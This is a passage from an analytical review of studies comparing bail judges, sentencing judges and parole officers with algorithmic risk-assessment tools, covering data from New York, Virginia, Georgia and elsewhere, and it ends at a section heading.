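The comparison with the tool is more certain than the comparison with a lottery. The 95% interval for the share of judges who did worse than the tool is about 78% to 100%, while the interval for the share who did worse than a lottery is about 41% to 97%. The tool did only slightly better than a lottery. Among the defendants it recommended releasing, the estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%, less than a percentage point below the rate for all defendants. When a court releases over 80% of people, even a good ranking cannot lower the misconduct rate by much, so a judge who does only slightly worse than the tool can also do worse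 than a lottery.

The main result holds up well in other respects. It was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by the harm it causes, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, the share was still at least 87%. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for noise, so bad luck does not explain the result.

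It is harder to rule out that judges were pursuing other aims. The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might still have been lenient with young people or those facing minor charges. The researchers repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool, so favoritism towards any of those groups is unlikely to explain the result. But a judge could still have released a defendant she knew to be risky because he was caring for a sick parent. That would break the rule she worked under and count against her in the study, even though she had seen the risk.

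### How the better judges differed

To study the judges' methods, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool. The stronger group contained the rest, some of whom probably also did worse than the tool. On average, though, defendants' misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the stronger group than under the tool, and 3.5 points higher under the weaker group.

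The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded facts. This suggests that they differed in how they used unrecorded information. To check, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. Such a model reproduces judges' habits, such as being strict with people on probation, but it cannot respond to anything outside the record.

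In the notation *g(X, U, ε)*, an imitation keeps the judge's use of recorded facts (*X*) and drops unrecorded information (*U*) and noise (*ε*). The stronger judges did better than their imitations because they gained more from unrecorded information than they lost to noise. The weaker judges lost more to noise than they gained, so they did worse than their imitations. Their use of recorded facts accounts for only about 0.7 of their 3.5 extra percentage points.

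Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers sorted the judges. If two groups treat recorded facts alike and one gets much better results, something other than how they treat those facts must explain the difference, and that could include luck. Judges' results are consistent over time, which suggests that luck is not the whole explanation.

The study identifies several things that may have misled the weaker judges:

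- **Details on the form.** They were less likely than the stronger judges to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, though neither detail was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people whose reports listed aggravating factors, though both did predict misconduct. The researchers do not publish the figures behind these statements about prediction.
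- **Other people's crimes.** After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. (The gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance.) Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants.
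- **Money bail.** They set it about 10 percentage points more often and did especially badly when they did. The reports contained no information about a defendant's finances, so a judge could easily set an amount that a safe defendant couldn't pay and a risky one could.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require money for release. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race, and the stronger judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. With so few judges, chance alone could produce differences close to these in size.

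The stronger judges may have reduced risk as well as predicting it. Compared with the weaker judges, they were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with particular people, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If such conditions prevent misconduct, these judges would have better results even without being better at choosing whom to release. The study does not separate the two explanations, so it suggests but does not prove that some judges detect hidden differences in risk.

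Neither years on the bench nor a law degree predicted whether a judge was in the stronger group. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

One possible reason is that judges seldom learn how their predictions turned out. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, members of the public predicted reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. Those who learned immediately whether each answer was right did fairly well against an algorithm, while those who didn't were considerably less accurate. Bail judges usually don't get immediate feedback either. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly informing them about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, but judges would still get no feedback on the people they detained.

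### Judges who decided from a form

The judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, using a report from the pretrial services agency. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him no questions. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders offered little information. Other cities may be similar. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018) describes mostly untrained bail judges who decide on the spot, with limited information and little or no interaction with defendants.

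"Unrecorded information" in this study therefore mostly means facts that appeared in the report but did not affect the score. The researchers reproduce one report in which the tool recommended release with regular in-person check-ins. It also described the defendant as homeless, charged with endangering the welfare of children, and already on release for similar charges. A pretrial officer had noted evidence of mental illness and a threat to other people, and recommended overriding the tool. Officers recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. In those cases the judge only had to decide whether to believe the officer, who had already identified the possible exception.

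The study is good evidence about judges who read a report quickly and adjust the tool's advice, but it provides little evidence about a judge who can question the defendant, hear both lawyers and take time to check what they tell her, as Harris County's magistrates at least partly can. Nobody can tell from five-minute hearings whether the useful facts from a full hearing would outweigh the misleading effect of the defendant's manner and appearance.

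### Judges and an algorithm in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used data from New York City to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model trained to predict misconduct, mainly missed court dates. The judges never saw the model's predictions, so the study tests their ordinary decisions, not their decisions to override a tool.

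Cases went to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could compare the algorithm with stricter judges using defendants whose behavior they could observe. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The algorithm can choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, leaving 80 releases with known outcomes. If fewer of those 80 reoffend than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra ten detentions better. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions about what those judges might have seen.

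They estimated that releasing people in the algorithm's order could cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' errors. The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating their extra detentions on the riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

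Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and following its predictions would have led to less misconduct than the judges' actual decisions did. The same was true of the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city. In both places, much of what made judges depart from their usual habits seems to have been noise.

These estimates still depend on assumptions about judges' aims. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions. He looked for decisions that no reasonable trade-off between jail and misconduct could explain. Suppose a judge releases some older defendants, and half of them commit misconduct. She also detains some younger defendants, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 40% of them would have done so if released. If she regards misconduct by both groups as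 equally serious, she has ranked their risk wrongly. Neither her leniency nor any unrecorded information she had can explain this, because an accurate judge would not detain the safer group and release the riskier one.

Rambachan found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes of this sort. This is compatible with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city, because the 20% is a minimum and the two figures measure different things. A judge can do somewhat worse than a tool without making any single mistake that researchers can prove from the data.

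Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved results in the cases where judges made systematic mistakes. However, Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* quotes Rambachan's conclusion that replacing every decision "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective". Someone who mainly wants to prevent misconduct could therefore judge full replacement differently from someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail.

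### A randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment

Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw the PSA's results, while the other studies simulate what would have happened under an algorithm. The trial covered 1,891 cases and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, was the first randomized field trial of a risk assessment tool's effect on judges. The judge could order a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, or a small or large cash bond.

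Random assignment lets researchers compare the two sets of decisions despite selective labels. Because the two groups of defendants are alike on average, about the same share of each would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that share is 70 in 100. If judges who see the PSA release 60 of those 70, and judges who don't see it release 57, the PSA has prevented three unnecessary detentions per 100 cases. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how any detained person would have behaved. The same reasoning applies to cash bonds if a bond prevents misconduct or keeps the defendant in jail.

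Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but seeing it made no significant difference, across race and gender, to how often they were too harsh or too lenient. The 70% may overstate the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. About 30% of the defendants had the main outcomes. At that rate, if the cases were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4 percentage points in either direction. A change of two or three points, which would affect a lot of people in a busy court, could easily have gone undetected.

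Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the decisions of judges who had not seen the PSA with the PSA's recommendations alone. The recommendations would have led to more errors overall than the judges made, particularly more cash bonds for people who would not have reoffended. This looks like the opposite of the results from New York and the mid-Atlantic city.

### Why the studies reach different results

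One likely reason is that the trial compared judges with the PSA's unadjusted recommendations, while the other studies compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. A harsher rule can make more errors even if it ranks people just as well. Suppose a judge and a tool rank 100 defendants in the same order, and 30 of them would reoffend.

| Place in the ranking | People | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
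|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Next riskiest | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Least risky | 60 | 12 | 48 |

If the judge requires cash only from the riskiest 20 people, she is too harsh with 10 of them and too lenient with 20 others, for a total of 30 errors. If the tool's recommendations require cash from the riskiest 40, they are too harsh with 22 of them and too lenient with 12 others, for a total of 34. The tool has more errors only because local officials, who decide what a score should lead to, set a stricter cutoff than the judge's. The trial may therefore show that the recommendations were too strict rather than that judges could see something the PSA missed.

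The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, whereas the PSA's developers used cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. A tool designed for one city has an advantage in that city. Advanced methods seem to matter less than local design. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model like Kleinberg's, the expected misconduct rate fell by only another 0.4 percentage points.

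The judges may have differed too. In the mid-Atlantic city, the misconduct rate for judges at the 90th percentile was 6.6 percentage points higher than for those at the 10th. With differences that large within one court, a study of a few judges could easily find that they beat the tool even if most of their colleagues would not.

Finally, a tool that predicts better than judges will improve decisions only if it changes the ones judges would otherwise get wrong. Judges may follow its advice mainly when they already agree with it and reject it when they are wrong. The trial could therefore show no benefit from giving judges a score even if most judges do predict worse than a good algorithm, as the New York and mid-Atlantic studies concluded.

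### Why bail results do not carry over to sentencing

Sentencing judges also weigh punishment and deterrence, so researchers cannot tell from a prison sentence how dangerous the judge thought the offender was. Angelova and colleagues give this as a reason their method is hard to use after the bail stage.

A sentencing judge may also know much more than a bail judge. She often has a presentence report, has heard from both lawyers and may have watched the defendant throughout a trial. The bail studies suggest that this extra information could make her predictions better or worse.

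A bail judge needs to predict what a defendant will do before his case ends, while a sentencing judge may have to predict what he will do after several years in prison, which may itself change his risk. A sentencing judge also rarely just chooses between release and detention. Two judges might send the same number of people to prison but for very different lengths of time, so researchers can't make the comparison fair just by matching the share of people each judge releases.

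## Overrides in sentencing, probation and parole

The most detailed evidence on how sentencing judges respond to a risk score comes from Virginia, whose courts adopted a tool for nonviolent offenders in 2002 but left judges free to ignore it.

### What Virginia's tool recommended

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To make room in its prisons, it also set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a tool to find the safest quarter. It used the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to identify facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community.

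The score described in Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) was based on the current offence, sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in adult jails or prisons added only nine.

The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If someone scored below a cutoff, a box was ticked on the cover sheet to recommend that the judge consider an alternative punishment. For a person facing a year or less in jail, this meant probation or another community sentence. A person facing prison could get probation or a shorter term in jail. Stevenson and Doleac call all of these "diversion". To find the score itself, a judge had to look through the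 other pages, which gave it in points rather than as a percentage chance of reoffending.

### Sentences changed but reoffending did not fall

To test whether the diversion recommendation affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and guideline sentences, so any difference in their actual sentences probably came from the recommendation. People who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

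Judges in Virginia followed only 44% of the tool's recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16% of the people it had not recommended. Prosecutors effectively made some of these decisions, because most felony convictions in the state came from guilty pleas, often with an agreed sentence, and the lawyers could see the score while they negotiated.

The tool could recommend only leniency, yet the share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges treated the lack of such a recommendation as a reason to be stricter. They estimate that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

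Moving prison time from lower-risk to higher-risk people should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by comparing the change in reoffending among eligible offenders with the change over the same years among people the tool did not cover. New felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points among eligible offenders relative to the others, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points (Stevenson and Doleac, *Online Appendix*, 2023). The published article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) therefore reports no detectable gain in public safety.

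The Virginia data do not support the explanation that prison made people more likely to offend after their release, cancelling any benefit from locking up riskier people. People just above the cutoff went to jail or prison more often than people just below it, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and still 6 points less likely after seven.

A better explanation is that the tool was poor at separating safe offenders from risky ones. Its AUC was 0.579, near the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built their own score with a machine-learning method and many more facts, including race, and reached only 0.591. They suggest that both figures are low because the tool covers people with similar, fairly minor offences, so few of them are easy to tell apart.

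A weak tool can produce only a small benefit, even if judges follow it. Among people who served no time, the riskiest tenth reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than the safest tenth. If, in every 1,000 cases, a court imprisoned 30 people from the riskiest tenth instead of 30 from the safest, it would prevent about four people from reoffending, or 0.4% of the 1,000. A change that small would fall within the margin of error in Virginia.

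### Which offenders judges treated differently

Judges might also have reduced the tool's benefit by rejecting its advice. The table shows how sentences differed among people with the same score and guideline sentence. The figures are calculated from Stevenson and Doleac's estimates, which also adjust for differences between judges and for the researchers' own risk score.

| Offender | Sentence compared with otherwise similar people |
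|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The tool already treated youth and unemployment as signs of higher risk. Judges partly offset both adjustments. They were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac think judges were showing mercy rather than misjudging risk, since courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for their crimes. If they are right, studies that treat every lenient decision about a risky young defendant as a bad prediction will underestimate judges.

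Neither mercy nor differences in predicted risk explain the longer sentences for Black offenders. Predicted risk is ruled out because the researchers' own score included race. Bias or details missing from the data might account for some of the gap. Adopting the tool did not measurably change racial disparities across the state, but in the courts that responded most to it, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders.

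Judges may also have departed from the advice because they saw risks that the tool missed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by checking whether judges were more lenient with people whom the researchers' own score rated as safer, and found no sign that they were. This suggests that judges were not correcting the way the tool weighed recorded facts. They may still have responded to unrecorded information, such as a threat or an offer of work, because the researchers' score didn't contain that either. The Virginia study also cannot show how well individual judges predict, because it did not compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate, the method Angelova and colleagues used for bail.

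### What full compliance would have meant

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation from the tool. The results depend heavily on whether people who faced prison are assumed to get probation or a shorter term in jail, since either sentence would have followed the recommendation.

In one version, everyone below the cutoff avoids jail and prison, and everyone else gets their actual sentence. The share of eligible offenders behind bars falls by about 19 percentage points. In another, people below the cutoff who faced prison get a year in jail, and everyone above it gets the average sentence for their score and guideline range. The share behind bars rises by about 5 points, probably because an average sentence is almost never zero, so judges no longer divert anyone above the cutoff. Average sentence length falls in all four versions that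 Stevenson and Doleac report.

All four versions are bad for young offenders. Adopting the tool raised the chance of incarceration for people under 23 by about 4 percentage points relative to older people. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase would have been 8 to 16 points. Their discretion therefore protected many young people from the tool's recommendations, but it also made the tool somewhat less effective at reducing crime.

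Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulation in the 2024 article resulted in fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. To estimate the increase, the researchers assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption would understate the increase if judges had detected dangers that the scores missed. The simulation shows a trade-off between imprisonment and crime, but it can't show whether the tool predicted better than the judges.

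### What judges thought of the advice

Brandon Garrett, John Monahan and colleagues surveyed Virginia's judges. Most agreed that risk should play some part in sentencing these offenders, but in the results that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they "always" or "almost always" considered the tool's results. Another 38% said they relied mainly on judicial experience, and one judge likened using the tool to going to a psychic.

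Some judges had practical reasons for rejecting the advice. Most said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Garrett and colleagues found that judges diverted more low-risk offenders in counties that offered options such as mental health treatment. A judge who thinks the score is right may still jail someone if the nearest treatment programme is full.

Judges also followed the tool's advice less over time. In the early years they diverted 45–50% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, but by 2017 the share had fallen to 35–40%. They may have found the tool unhelpful, or the early training may have worn off.

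In Virginia's separate tool for sexual offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the guideline sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the limit unchanged. Judges therefore gained permission to be stricter but not more lenient. People just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But after the state introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24% on average.

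Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges political cover. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint a judge, and many judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have. A low score lets a judge point to a second opinion. Albright offers a similar explanation for lenient recommendations at bail. The political cover explanation fits less well with sexual assault, for which Stevenson and Doleac report longer sentences in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023). But the state changed how it calculated guideline sentences for sexual assault at the same time, so the two crimes are hard to compare.

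Other places may have benefited more than Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, who combined 22 studies of what happened when agencies adopted risk tools. The odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. If 40% of a court's offenders had been incarcerated and 30% had reoffended, those changes would reduce incarceration to about 30% and reoffending to about 27%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

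### Parole officers in Georgia

Probation and parole officers can often formally change a person's risk level or level of supervision, which leaves a clearer record than a judge's sentence does. They may also know the person well, although many set the level soon after release.

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. A tool scored each person from 1 to 10. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision, the strictest level, for 9 or 10. The study looked at the 8,352 people whose scores were right next to a boundary between levels. For 15% of them, officers chose a stricter level than the tool recommended, and for 11% they chose a more lenient one.

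The table shows the share of each group who were arrested again within three years.

| Recommended level | Officer followed it | Officer was stricter | Officer was more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialized | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

After adjusting for differences in people's records and circumstances, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides reduced rearrest by 5 to 8 percentage points. Lenient overrides had no clear effect, which suggests that officers saved some effort without causing more crime. The researchers conclude that officers use their discretion well.

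That conclusion would be stronger if officers had chosen people for overrides at random. Assamidanov and Powell say that Georgia assigned parolees to officers randomly, but their main analysis compares parolees who received overrides with those who did not, and officers chose who received them. On average, the parolees whom officers supervised more strictly than the tool recommended were about a year older than those for whom officers followed the tool, and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes but more convictions for violence. The more strictly supervised group may have been less likely to be arrested for any crime at all, even if officers were right to worry about a serious one.

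If we treat the officers' decisions as predictions of rearrest, some were the wrong way round. Among people recommended for high supervision, those whom officers watched more closely had a lower rearrest rate than those whom they watched less. This may be because officers picked people who were safer than average, or because they picked riskier people and then made them safer through supervision.

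Suppose people with a certain score have a 55% risk of rearrest, and an officer correctly identifies a group among them whose risk is 65%. She supervises that group more strictly, and only 50% are rearrested. A researcher who checks her accuracy will see that the group did better than average and count her overrides as mistakes, although she was right about the risk and reduced it.

This complicates research on the accuracy of overrides, which has been less favorable to officers. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied sexual offenders in Canada, and Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) studied people under federal supervision in the United States. In both studies, officers who changed a risk level usually raised it, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Stricter supervision might explain part of the loss in accuracy, but officers may also have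 raised levels because they feared a serious crime, even an unlikely one.

In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied pretrial officers, who calculate risk scores and advise bail judges. She describes personal, professional and organizational pressures that lead them to override a tool, so an override does not always mean that the officer disagrees with the forecast.

### Predictions in the laboratory

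Laboratory studies, such as those Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, avoid many of these problems by asking people only for a prediction. Participants, who were members of the public, earned more money for better predictions. The researchers already knew what the defendants had gone on to do, so they could score people and algorithms on the same cases.

In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid that compared people with COMPAS, the human participants did relatively well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this was probably because the participants received immediate feedback. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) tested people without immediate feedback, they did worse.

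Feedback can raise a participant's accuracy without helping her judge which defendants are more likely to reoffend. Suppose that 20 out of 100 defendants reoffend. A participant who guesses at random, predicting reoffending half the time, will be right in about 50 cases. If she learns from feedback that most defendants do not reoffend, she can predict "no" every time and be right in 80. She has learned only the overall rate, which a court could have told her.

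Defenders of judicial discretion can object that these studies leave out the judge's main advantage, which is access to unrecorded information (*U*). Participants see only recorded facts (*X*). Those who predict less accurately than an algorithm weigh these facts less well, but they had no chance to notice anything else. This is a good objection to using laboratory studies as evidence about whole hearings.

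The same studies also make prediction easier than it is in court. Sharad Goel and colleagues, whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, point out that participants always receive a short list of relevant facts in the same form. A judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and clinical opinions, some of which may mislead her. Leaving out this material removes noise as well as useful information missing from the list, so people might do better or worse with a full file.

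Studies outside the laboratory suggest that extra information often fails to help. In Grove and Meehl's comparisons, people usually had more information than the formula but rarely beat it, and most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the tool. The objection limits what the laboratory studies can show, but it doesn't explain why people also do badly when they have more information.

Giving people a tool's prediction doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, participants changed their answers in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. These participants had no unrecorded information to add, so most of their departures from the advice must have come from weighing the same facts differently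 or from noise.

### How far the results match those from bail

Judges often reject recommendations at both bail and sentencing, but in different directions. The mid-Atlantic bail judges were far more likely to override a recommendation to detain than one to release, while Virginia's judges overrode most recommendations for leniency. One likely reason is that bail judges need grounds to jail someone who has not been convicted, whereas the Virginia guidelines had already recommended jail or prison for everyone the tool assessed.

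Giving judges a score also made little measurable difference to reoffending in Virginia or in the randomized trial of the PSA. The explanation may differ from the one for the bail studies. In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so noise is a plausible reason for the bad results. Judges in Virginia could also consider youth and blame, so similar departures from the score's advice are weaker evidence that they predicted badly.

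The bail studies also identified a minority of judges who did better than the tool. The Virginia study provides no similar estimate, so some sentencing judges may use their fuller files to predict well, but research on how judges handle information gives some reason to doubt it. In a bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a simple two-factor rule best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. They also report that American federal courts say they weigh up to 13 factors when deciding whether a trademark will confuse consumers, but two seem to decide most cases. If sentencing judges work similarly, a longer report will improve their predictions only when it changes the few facts they use.

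## Whether a richer tool could capture the missing features

Some relevant facts cannot become data before the judge has to decide. This weakens one reply to the argument for judicial discretion, which is that developers could give a tool whatever a judge can learn. Developers might still make better use of the facts they already record, and they might record more. A tool could also use every fact in a long report, while sentencing judges may use only a few.

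These possibilities affect different parts of a forecast's error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the average squared error of a prediction into two components:

- **Irreducible error** is how much outcomes vary among people with the same recorded facts.
- **Learning error** is the average squared gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with those facts.

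A better formula can reduce only the learning error. The other component, the irreducible error, is fixed only for a given list of facts, so recording another useful fact can lower it. In the earlier example of 100 people with the same score, the irreducible error was 0.24 when the tool ignored the useful feature, and it would fall to 0.2175 if developers recorded that feature.

### Better formulas for the same facts

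Stevenson and Doleac built an alternative score for Virginia that combined a better formula with more recorded facts. The formula was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. The added facts included race, exact age, the totals from the sentencing guideline worksheets and a fuller criminal record. The new score raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.591. In 1,000 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, it would rank about 12 more pairs correctly than the state's tool.

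Stevenson and Doleac consider 0.591 close to the best achievable in this setting. That limit applies to predictions made from the state's sentencing records, which would not include a threat or an offer of housing. The result suggests that Virginia's simple points system used most of the information it had, but it does not show how much a judge could improve predictions with information from outside the records.

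Elsewhere, machine learning has a mixed record against older formulas for predicting crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this is because machine learning helps most when the data contain complicated patterns, as text, audio and video often do. Risk assessment tools typically use a few facts, such as age, criminal history and employment, so a weighted sum may already capture most of their predictive value. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, too, replacing the points system with machine learning improved results only slightly.

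A language model might also improve a forecast by drawing on general knowledge about crime from its training text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a test of this on data from a trial that recorded defendants' reoffending. A language model predicted reoffending from the recorded facts, but its predictions did not significantly improve on what those facts and a random forest already explained. The paper also reports that prior history did not predict reoffending in this dataset, although other research links the two. General knowledge can therefore be wrong for a particular group of defendants.

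### Predicting reoffending from written messages

Language models should be more useful when they can read material that a points system cannot use. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 200,000 short messages between residents of low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest. The residents, who had histories of crime and substance use, wrote the messages as part of their therapy, to praise good behavior or to correct someone who had broken the rules.

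The researchers used BERT, a language model, to convert the messages into lists of 768 numbers that represent their meaning. From these they built a profile of the language each resident sent and received. They trained models to predict who would return to prison or jail within three years, and tested them on residents whose outcomes the models had not used. The AUC was slightly above 0.5 with only the facts known before entry, and 0.70 to 0.72 with the messages.

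This large improvement shows that written material can contain information about future conduct that a short list of facts leaves out. But the starting point was unusually weak. Many tools reach an AUC of 0.65 or more from age and criminal record, so the messages might add much less to one of those. About a quarter of the 982 women and 1,649 men in the study returned to custody, which leaves only a few hundred such cases to learn from. Some of the improvement may come from conduct that staff could record more simply, such as how often other residents corrected someone.

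A sentencing judge could not have used these messages, because the residents wrote them while serving their time, over an average stay of about 120 days. Nath and colleagues propose updating such predictions during the stay and using them to direct help to residents at higher risk. Parole boards might have similar material, but a judge would more likely have a presentence report, which neither of these language-model studies tested. Because such a report contains the probation officer's impressions, a model trained on presentence reports might predict well partly by reproducing the officer's judgment, including any bias in it.

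### What a survey with 12,942 facts missed

A very large dataset can still leave out much of what is needed to predict a child's grades. The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American children born around 2000. By the time they were nine, it had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's family, school, neighbourhood and behavior. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used this information to predict six outcomes, including the children's grades at 15. They could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades were known. On other children, the best model's squared error was only 19% lower than the error from predicting the average grade for everyone.

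Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why. They chose many of the children because their grades were far from the best model's prediction. The table shows three of these children, under invented names. Grades run from 1.00 to 4.00.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term studying in the basement, where he often played video games |
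| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and relatives gave her a home and other support |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the most negative answer on the survey was "not very close" |

Charles moved to the basement after the survey had collected its information, so no extra question could have captured the move. The same was true of the events that led a girl called Bella to struggle, her father's unexpected death and her mother's depression. A judge could not have foreseen such events either.

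Lola's and Hennessey's cases are more favorable to a judge. At a hearing, a lawyer could describe a defendant's helpful neighbour or explain how bad things are at home. Developers could also add questions about both, but the interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The important factors varied from family to family. One boy had a landlord who built him a home gym, and another child had a wealthy mentor from another state. A question about either would be irrelevant to almost everyone else.

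Adding questions also makes it harder to learn how the answers relate to reoffending. Suppose developers have 2,000 past cases and record five yes-or-no facts about each. Five facts have 32 possible combinations, with an average of about 62 cases each. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, with about two cases each, and 20 facts have more than a million, most of which match no past case. Developers can avoid this problem by assuming that each fact has a separate effect, as a points system does, but then the tool misses any pattern in which the effect of one fact depends on another.

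*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), the working paper that preceded the article, explains why more data may not solve the problem. Adding cases reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged, while adding facts about each case reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Adding both could make predictions better or worse, depending on whether there are enough new cases to learn from the new facts. Governments hold records on far more people than a survey can reach, but the facts in those records may be less useful.

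The interviews are limited as evidence about prediction because the families knew how the children had turned out, and people can find a plausible cause for almost any outcome. Other children may have had equally helpful neighbours and still got bad grades. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, a precaution against influencing the answers, but the families still answered with hindsight.

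Reoffending may also be easier to predict than grades at 15. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the outcome is very near, or when its past values predict its future ones well. Bail decisions usually require predictions over a shorter period than the six years in the grades study, and a criminal record is a history of what the tool tries to predict. But sentencing judges often have to look further ahead, which leaves more time for events to change what a defendant does.

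### How to test whether an expert adds information

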